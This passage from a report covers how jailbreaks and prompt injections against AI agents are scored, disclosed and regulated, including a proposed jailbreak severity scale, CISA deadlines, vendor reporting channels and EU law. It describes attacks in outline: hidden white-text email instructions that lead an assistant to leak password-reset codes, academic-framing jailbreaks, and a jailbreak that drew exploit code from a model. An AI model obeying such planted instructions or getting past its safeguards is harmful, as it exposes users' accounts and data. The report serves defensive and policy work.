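| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique |

The sum gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

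Unlike CVSS, CJS takes account of reliability. The capability gain is lower if only some of the model's answers are good and an expert has to pick them out. In a June outline quoted by Resilient Cyber, Anthropic also gave jailbreaks that need many retries a low score for weaponisation. Because CJS also scores discoverability, a jailbreak's severity level can change even if the model doesn't. A technique can score zero on that axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it scores the maximum once it is public.

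After adding up the scores, assessors can use their judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one especially dangerous result, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may combine with another unresolved jailbreak to create a greater danger. Or it may exploit something so fundamental to the model that a fix will take a long time.

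Under the last reason, the lack of a fix counts toward the score, which it doesn't in CVSS 4.0. But vendors will have to apply this reason selectively, since Anthropic thinks that no model can be made fully robust to jailbreaks. The rule against lowering a level stops a vendor from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing for a lower level, but the vendor can still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with.

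Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

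This makes sense for a vendor deciding how urgently to respond, because blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would protect nobody. It also means that a CJS level needs a date, and that vendors should reassess old levels before relying on them. The rule's weakness is that it counts other companies' models as existing tools. If five developers release models that can all be made to find the same dangerous flaws, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to the other four, even though attackers may be much better off than before the releases.

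The rule also suits Anthropic. According to Resilient Cyber, the company's tests showed that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations that led to Fable 5's brief suspension. That jailbreak would presumably have scored very low on this scale. The comparison with other tools is still relevant, but someone other than the model's developer should make it.

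Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about who controls the scale. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and a scale that belongs to the companies it is used to grade will have trouble gaining credibility. Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to join an existing project, and considers AIVSS the best fit. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so this suggestion isn't disinterested either. The underlying worry is reasonable, because results would be hard to compare if every developer and regulator had its own scale.

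Resilient Cyber also points out that the draft doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. AIVSS covers that difference better. CJS would also be the wrong scale for an indirect injection such as the email with white text. That attack steals a password-reset code without teaching the attacker anything about hacking, so its capability gain and its level would both be zero.

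### SSVC and CISA's directive

A security team that uses any of these scores still has to decide what to fix and when. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed, produces that decision directly. It uses a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Vendors and deployers have different trees because they make different decisions.

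The US government now relies on this approach. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that is compulsory for most civilian federal agencies, sets deadlines for fixing flaws according to four questions:

1. Is the vulnerable asset publicly exposed?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
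4. Does the attacker gain total control of the asset, or only partial control?

The four answers can combine in sixteen ways. If they all point to danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*. For less dangerous combinations, the limit is 14 or 60 days. If none of the four conditions applies, the agency can wait for the asset's next major upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that in CISA's early analysis of one large agency, 1% of cases needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

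Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can get more time to patch a system by taking it off the internet. Adjusting deadlines to exposure in this way would also suit AI agents, whose owners can often reduce the danger before a patch exists by removing a tool or blocking text from untrusted sources.

The questions suit AI agents less well. According to Inside Privacy, an agency must keep track of assets that outsiders can reach at a routable IP address, meaning one that works across the internet. An email assistant on an internal network may have no such address, so the agency would answer that the assistant isn't exposed. But a stranger can still reach it by emailing its owner. For an agent, it is more useful to ask whether untrusted content can get into the model's input.

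The question about control can also lead assessors to understate the harm. The email with white text steals a password-reset code without taking over the computer the assistant runs on, so an assessor would probably answer "partial control". An attacker could send the email to thousands of people automatically. According to Tenable, a flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed asset and can be exploited automatically has a 60-day deadline. That seems long for an assistant with access to its owner's whole inbox.

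CISA says it publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE number, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVE records had SSVC data from CISA when the directive came out. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data to fill the gap, but the figure suggests that agencies will have to answer many of the questions themselves. They will get no help with flaws that have no CVE number, such as those Aonan Guan found in three vendors' GitHub agents. Even if attackers exploited such a flaw widely, it would be missing from CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws by CVE number. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, also depends on CVE records.

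Agencies had until 9 August to change their processes and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, will make its matching rules mandatory on the same day. Many hosted agents are cloud services, so vendors that sell them to the government may also have to answer these questions.

### Does CVSS need to measure risk?

Defenders of CVSS argue that much of this criticism should be directed at customers who rank flaws by base score alone. FIRST says in its guidance that CVSS measures severity, not risk. The base score describes features of the flaw that are the same for every customer. Customers are supposed to combine it with what they know about their own systems and current attacks, and CVSS includes optional metrics to help them do so.

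This is largely right, and CISA's directive is compatible with it, since technical impact remains one of the directive's four questions. The US government was among those that had relied too heavily on the score. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that CISA ended the requirement for agencies to use CVSS to set priorities by revoking its earlier directives. Which other systems an agent can reach also depends mostly on the customer, who decides, for example, whether to connect it to payroll, so no vendor could express that in one number for every customer.

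The defence is weaker for the other two omissions, which are how often an injection succeeds and whether a small change of wording gets round the patch. These are technical facts about the flaw and the fix, and a customer can't work them out from knowledge of its own network. The vendor can measure them, and a scale of technical severity might be expected to include them.

There is still a good reason to keep a success rate out of the formula. The same model can have very different rates in different settings, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and a rate changes whenever the vendor updates the model or an attacker finds better wording. A base score is supposed to stay the same, but one that included the rate would be out of date within weeks, and readers couldn't tell why from the score alone.

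Vendors could instead publish the attack's success rate beside the score. For the shared-document attack, an advisory could give the CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3 with its vector, followed by the success rates the vendor measured before and after the fix. The rates would be unnecessary when the flaw is a harness that checks only the beginning of a web address, because that attack works every time until the vendor corrects the comparison. CVSS can rate such a flaw about as well as it rates a bug in ordinary software such as curl.

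## Reporting and publishing flaws that have no complete fix

A finder who reports a flaw privately also has to decide when to publish it and how much to reveal. Finders usually wait for a fix or a deadline, but a prompt injection or jailbreak may never have a complete fix.

### What a 90-day deadline achieves

The best-known deadline comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team of Google researchers who look for flaws in widely used software. They give the vendor 90 days to release a fix. If it does, they publish the technical details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise they publish on day 90, unless the vendor commits to a fix within another 14 days.

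For more than a decade, the researchers had let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws never got one. Attackers regularly found the same flaws independently. Vendors have done much better under the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws in the team's records from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the extra 14 days. The team published only 60 (3%) without a fix. Vendors may have improved for other reasons too, but Project Zero says one vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

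Google Project Zero argues that publishing the few flaws that remain unfixed does little harm, because each report usually covers one part of a longer attack, leaving an attacker with a lot of work to do, and a patch normally follows soon. Neither reason applies to prompt injection. Anyone can paste a working injection into an email without further work, and a complete patch may not be coming.

Some people think the 90-day period no longer suits ordinary software either. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security expert Himanshu Anand thinks the assumptions behind it have failed, including the assumption that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. But Project Zero adopted deadlines partly because it didn't believe that. If more people now find each flaw, that strengthens the case for having a deadline as well as for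 making it shorter.

Finders have previously dealt with flaws that nobody could completely fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that experts consider unpatchable in general. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline for Spectre and the related Meltdown flaws to 216 days. The extra time let vendors reduce the danger but not remove every form of Spectre.

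A deadline can do the same for an agent. Suppose the vendor of the email assistant has 90 days, and retraining lowers the success rate of a hidden request from 60% to 1%. If the finder then publishes the request and an attacker sends it to 1,000 assistants, the attacker can expect about 10 thefts instead of 600. The deadline has prevented most of the harm, but the published request is still a usable attack, and another 90 days might not change that. The date makes more sense as a deadline for warning users. By then the vendor should have reduced the success rate, measured what remains and told customers which permissions to restrict.

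The non-profit evaluator Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that distinguishes between flaws partly by whether they can be fixed. For a security vulnerability with a specific and feasible fix, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling the developer before publishing. For most flaws in a model's behaviour, it decides case by case, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw during the wait and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. It classes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request, as security vulnerabilities. This classification is slightly awkward because a developer may be able to block one such jailbreak but not the next.

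Developers who build on someone else's model also need time. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, notes that a fix protects users only after the maker of the finished product includes it and users install it. Project Zero is therefore trying out a short public notice that a flaw exists, published about a week after each report. The notice gives no technical details, so it would also be safe for many agent flaws, and companies that use the affected model would know to ask about it.

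### Publish, share or wait

A finder broadly has four choices, and each benefits different people.

| Choice | Who gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the class of attack | Users and developers learn what to guard against | Nobody else can test the exact attack |
| Publish the working attack | Defenders can test their own products, and researchers can check the claim | Attackers can copy it |
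| Share it privately | The recipients can respond before attackers learn of it | Other affected vendors and the public stay unaware |
| Wait | The vendor gets more time and avoids bad publicity | Users keep trusting a product that attackers may already be exploiting |

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in long conversations, describes the general strategies that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but withholds the exact prompts. The researcher notified none of the three vendors, reasoning that these strategies were already well known. That is a good reason not to hold back the paper, but the researcher could still have shared the exact prompts privately with the vendors so they could test their safeguards.

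A finder can also report a flaw privately first and publish it later. In 2023 researchers, some of them at Google, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published the attack after 90 days.

The security researcher Michael Bargury argues that finders should usually publish working prompt injections at once. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), he writes that blocking one prompt does little for users because another turns up, often the same day, so a vendor that calls the flaw fixed gives its customers a false sense of security. He compares injections to malware, which security teams at rival companies share information about as soon as they can. Nobody reports each new malware sample to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability. Bargury would keep private disclosure for mistakes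 in an agent's architecture that the vendor can correct, presumably including the ones Meged found in Claude Code.

The comparison has a weakness that Bargury partly acknowledges. Defenders often share only a hash of malware, a short code calculated from the file that lets others recognise it without being able to run it. A hash is little use against an injection, because changing one word changes the hash. Defenders would need the text itself, which is a working attack. Newer models have also made working injections scarcer, so one that succeeds against a model as resistant as Claude Opus 5 is worth more to an attacker than most injections were when Bargury wrote.

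His argument about users is more convincing. If the email assistant's owner sees a demonstration of the theft, she can disconnect the assistant from her inbox, even if the vendor has no fix. Publishing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon doesn't help her protect herself, because only the developers and perhaps the government can respond. A finder should consider who could act on the information as well as whether a fix exists. This favours publishing injections against agents fairly early and in detail, and privately reporting jailbreaks that reveal dangerous knowledge.

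### One jailbreak and five companies

Private reporting becomes complicated when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, for example when a researcher finds a technique that gets models from five companies to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what individual companies offer for reporting jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

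| Company | Where the finder can report it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty programme, if Anthropic accepts the finder | A confidentiality agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has resolved |
| OpenAI | A bounty programme, if OpenAI accepts the finder | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Google doesn't promise to act, and neither has room to explain the method |
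| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply |
| Meta | No official route for jailbreaks | The finder must look for a personal contact |

A finder who signs OpenAI's agreement may no longer be free to tell Google about the same technique, a position Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as legally ambiguous. A company can run a reporting programme without such terms, as Anthropic does in its separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. That programme pays nothing, but anyone can report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected vendors and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

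Apart from any legal duty to inform the authorities, these arrangements commit each company only to dealing with its own products, and none obliges it to warn competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed an agreement to share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public figures on how much the companies use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The finder therefore has to contact each organisation, and *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms for a dozen of them could take a day or more.

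The finder could instead go to the CERT Coordination Center or to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform, both of which accept reports about any company's AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore exaggerate when they write that researchers have nowhere safe to report dangerous flaws. But many AI researchers have never heard of these coordinators, and a coordinator can't force a developer to respond.

### The FLARE-AI survey

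Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for sending one report to many recipients. These included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from security bodies such as CISA, and from public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Most of the organisations were North American or European. In some consultations, security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had already found.

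The study identified five problems:

1. Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing ones, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.
2. Each system accepts different flaws and classifies them in its own way.
3. The forms ask for very different amounts of information, from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's, and often omit details that developers need.
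4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who are affected.
5. Few systems explain what to do with evidence that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports or coordinating a response, though their operators may not use it with competitors. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first. It matters even more when there is no complete fix, because the vendor may have only until publication to reduce attacks' success rate and prepare a warning.

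### How FLARE-AI handles a report

Suppose a finder shows that the white-lettered email works on assistants built on three companies' models, but knows of no real theft. FLARE-AI would handle the report as follows:

1. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder answers no, yes and no, so the tool treats the flaw as a vulnerability. Its other categories are hazards, security incidents and other real-world incidents.
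2. The finder fills in six required fields and as many of the optional ones as they like, up to about 30 in all. The optional details include steps to reproduce the attack and statistics on how often it works.
3. The tool suggests recipients based on the models the finder has named. These can include the developers, coordinators and incident databases.
4. The finder chooses among them and sends the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

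If the abuse-material answer is yes, the tool refuses the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform the center uses for cases with several vendors. The center's staff review each report and, if it merits a response, contact the affected vendors. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. This should help with flaws that affect several products, because a finder has often examined only one.

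FLARE-AI has been available as a public demonstration since 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues explain that at its release it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The paper describes finders choosing from dozens of recipients, but in the demonstration they have to download the report and contact most of those recipients in the usual way.

Nobody has yet shown that the tool gets more flaws reported or fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, sorting speed and coordination to future research. Their sessions with security researchers tested whether people could use the form, but not what recipients did with the reports. Some of those researchers feared that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. Specialists quoted in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que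 conozcas* expect the tool to need the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate reports.

In August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, presented SAFE, a platform for exchanging reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). SAFE may operate alongside FLARE-AI, and unless the two can exchange reports, finders will have one more form to fill in.

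### Appeals panels and clearing houses

A better reporting form doesn't help a finder whose report the vendor rejects. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed that vendors should not have the final decision. Each vendor would publish a detailed model card stating its system's purpose and known limits, and a finder would submit outputs that contradict the card. The vendor would check whether the outputs support the finder's claim and whether the flaw is in scope. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the vendor didn't want to show the finder.

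Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly than FLARE-AI does, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They expect models to make mistakes, so one spam message that gets past a filter wouldn't usually count, but a repeatable way of getting past it would. The vendor would keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly because a flaw may return when the model changes. Rerunning saved examples suits agents well, though it has the limits of any fixed test.

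The weak point is that vendors write the cards. In one of the paper's examples of an acceptable statement, the vendor says that its model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by bringing widespread uses of a model into scope even if the vendor never planned for them. The process has had one large trial, at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, with hundreds of participants and a panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the trial showed that the approach is feasible, but a conference can't show whether a company would accept a ruling that cost it money.

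*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a permanent AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would receive standard reports and send them to everyone affected, from model developers to the companies that build applications. It would also decide how long sensitive flaws should stay private and handle vendors' requests for more time. FLARE-AI implements the standard report and part of the routing, but it doesn't set or enforce deadlines.

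Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check finders' identities, grade every jailbreak on the same scale and notify all affected developers at once. After a limited wait, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund provided by the developers, and release statistics such as how long each developer took to fix a jailbreak. Those times would need to be reported alongside how often the jailbreak still works after the fix. The clearing house would also need very good security, since its files would contain working attacks on most of the leading models.

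The CERT Coordination Center already does this kind of work for ordinary software, and it dealt with machine learning before language-model agents appeared. In 2019 it issued a notice about a flaw that the company Skylight Cyber had found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. The flaw never received a CVE number, as Cattell and colleagues point out, which shows that a coordinator can warn the public without a CVE record.

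### Safe harbour and usage policies

To test a model for jailbreaks, a researcher has to ask it for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. The terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A safe harbour, the developer's promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules, may not cover jailbreak testing if the developer's security programme excludes jailbreaks.

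HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. They also agree not to sue over it, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else takes action against them over authorised work.

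The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. For example, the maker of an email assistant might adopt it while relying on another company's model and a third company's mail service. The maker can permit attacks on its own harness, but it can't waive the model developer's usage policy. If the finder's test prompts break that policy, the developer could still close the finder's account or take legal action. The maker would have to support the finder in a legal dispute, which helps but isn't the same as permission. A safe harbour also can't make it lawful to possess illegal images.

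Some finders now press companies to offer this protection. Transluce may publish a flaw without first telling its developer if the developer lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

### Vendors' objections to wider sharing

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both may be right, since a developer can quickly block a known class while the general weakness remains. But the developer needs detailed reports even to block a known class.

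Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication, because doing so has increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Vendors can reasonably cite this experience as an argument against wider sharing. However, Project Zero usually needs only one vendor to write a fix, whereas a jailbreak that works on five companies' models requires all five to respond. The finder could limit the risk by telling only the developers whose models are known to be vulnerable.

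Companies also have self-interested reasons for keeping reports to themselves. A developer may not want to help a competitor or admit that its safeguards failed. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help prove negligence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear is why some people who report flaws get no response, but they don't show this for any particular case.

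They accept that confidentiality agreements address a real danger, since criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. As a compromise, they propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but letting finders tell governments and other affected developers immediately and publish a general account after a fix or a set period. Vendors could adopt these terms now, without waiting for a clearing house. One practical reason to do so is that some finders who refuse to sign the current agreements post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

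## Legal duties and government action

Vendors have mostly been free to decide whom to tell about a flaw in an agent. That changed in the European Union on 11 September 2026, when the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), began requiring manufacturers to report certain flaws to the authorities within 24 hours. The act sets security rules for connected products of every kind, including baby monitors and smart door locks, so vendors of agents have to work out how its wording applies to flaws they may never fully remove.

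### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements" that the manufacturer supplies commercially and that people are likely to connect to a device or network. The term means a software or hardware product, together with any remote data processing that it needs to perform one of its functions and that runs on software the manufacturer developed or is responsible for.

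Claude Code seems to fit easily. Programmers install the harness on their own computers, and it would be useless without the model on Anthropic's servers. Because Anthropic develops both, the model probably counts as part of the product. Whether the email assistant's model also counts depends on how the vendor supplies the assistant and who made the model.

| Form of the email assistant | Likely position under the Act |
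|---|---|
| The vendor's own app and model | The Act covers both |
| The vendor's app with another company's hosted model | The Act covers the app, but the model probably isn't part of its remote data processing |
| A website with no app | Probably outside the Act |
| Free open-source software that its makers don't profit from | Outside the Act |

Under the third row, a hosted assistant could be covered when its owner opens the vendor's phone app but not when she uses only a browser, although the same white-lettered email works on both. Cloud services outside the Act may still fall under NIS2, a separate directive on network security, if the provider is at least a medium-sized company.

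In the second row, the hosted model is arguably a component of the app. If so, from December 2027 a vendor that finds a vulnerability in the model will have to report it to the model's developer, which finders now do voluntarily. The vendor wouldn't have to warn other companies that use the model.

### Reporting within 24 hours

The European Union's Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broader than the definition for CVE records, so a vendor can't avoid the Act by calling an injection path a weakness. But the reporting duty covers only actively exploited vulnerabilities, where reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. Meged's demonstrations against Claude Code would not have triggered this duty, because he was a researcher reporting to the vendor.

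Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including attacks that put malicious code into a product. In February, attackers caused such an incident when they stole Cline's publishing token and released a tampered version. If this happened now to a product the Act covers, the manufacturer would have to report it even if the mistake was in its own workflow rather than the product.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
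|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that criminals have used the white-lettered email to steal password-reset codes. The vendor must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a filter on 19 October, the final report is due by 2 November.

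The words "or mitigating" make these deadlines workable for a flaw without a complete fix, because the vendor can file the final report after adding a filter. They also allow the vendor to treat the matter as finished while the injection path is still open. If criminals reword the email in November and get past the filter, the Act's definitions don't make clear whether they have exploited the same vulnerability or a new one. The vendor should report it again, because otherwise the authorities' final report would describe a measure that no longer works.

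The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers submit each report once, through a shared platform. The platform was due to be ready by 11 September, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, the European Commission's page on the reporting duties. When a vulnerability has no fix or mitigation, ENISA must arrange for the details to reach only those who need them, a precaution that suits working prompt injections.

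Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what users can do about it. If a manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may tell users itself. Three vendors did not tell customers about the thefts that Aonan Guan demonstrated through their GitHub agents. The new duty would have required them to do so only if criminals had used the same flaws.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for exploited flaws, but a customer complaint or news story can start the reporting period. The duty to report continues after support for a product ends. Reliable evidence is hard to get for agents because a theft through prompt injection can look like the agent's normal work, so a vendor that keeps few records of what its agent did may never have to report anything.

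Some companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court. Under the Act, notifying doesn't in itself increase the notifier's liability. A court could presumably still consider the flaw itself.

### Selling an agent with a known injection path

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point for reports. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Many of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' study would have to set up a reporting channel.

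One of these duties is especially awkward for agents. Under the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". It is unclear how a vendor could meet this requirement when selling an email assistant that strangers can sometimes control.

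Read literally, the requirement would keep most such assistants off the market, because the vendor knows about the injection path and attackers can use it. It would also bar agents that could do little harm if attacked this way, which seems an unlikely aim for a law that requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks".

A vendor could instead argue that the path becomes an exploitable vulnerability only when somebody finds a working exploit route, so it can sell the product once it has blocked every route it knows about. This argument is convincing, at least for data theft, if the vendor has removed the assistant's ability to send anything out, but much less so if it has only added a filter. A vendor whose own tests show that attackers succeed in 0.4% of attempts knows that the assistant is exploitable, even if it has blocked every prompt that worked. This reading would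 also reward vendors for testing less.

The vendor's best argument is that the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The vendor would record the injection path in its assessment, restrict what the assistant can do, measure the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable. But "where applicable" may refer only to requirements that make no sense for a particular product, such as a rule about passwords for a device that has none. Under the Act, a manufacturer must also clearly justify treating a requirement as not applicable, and the fact that a flaw is permanent is not obviously a good justification.

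The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that supervise products to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to Freshfields' summary of the guidance in *Product Risks Today* (2026), a manufacturer that discovers an exploitable vulnerability shortly before a launch can weigh the danger against a real reason for fixing it slightly later, such as a coming release that will also fix other vulnerabilities. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves.

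ENISA has separate advice for flaws that come up after release. According to Freshfields, a manufacturer may fix a vulnerability, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period or postpone the fix. The manufacturer should record its reasons, put somebody in charge, set a date to review the decision and track any accepted risk until a release fixes the problem.

Both sets of advice support a risk-based reading, but they fit cases where a fix is delayed better than cases where none exists. The vendor may never release a fix that closes the email assistant's injection path, so it would have to renew its acceptance of the risk at every review. The advice on cost also limits which risks the vendor can accept. If it could stop the assistant from opening web addresses, and keeps the feature only because customers like it, it would have a weak case for accepting the risk of thefts through that route.

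The requirement applies when a manufacturer places a product on the market, according to Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, which paraphrases the Commission's answers to common questions. The duty to handle vulnerabilities covers those discovered later. However, an update that affects whether the product meets the security requirements can count as a "substantial modification". A vendor that gives its assistant a new way to send data out may therefore have to check again whether it can lawfully supply the assistant.

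Freshfields says new EU product liability rules will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer will generally remain responsible for a defect if it could have supplied a security update and didn't. A customer who lost money to a prompt injection could argue that the vendor should have issued an update that removed a dangerous permission.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

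Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. An incident is serious if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A finder's proof that an agent obeys hidden instructions is not a serious incident if no such harm has resulted, so Article 73 creates no general duty to report flaws.

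Even the incident duty has little effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new start dates for the rules on high-risk systems, depending on the type of system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

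Under Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and declaring that it has done so. The meaning of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" will therefore matter under both laws.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

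The US government's reaction to one jailbreak was much more drastic than a request for a report. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

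After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

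The government cited national security, and on 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic disputed how dangerous the jailbreak was. It tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards block as a precaution. These findings are a good reason to doubt that the jailbreak justified a worldwide suspension. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and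 the government has given much less detail about its reasoning.

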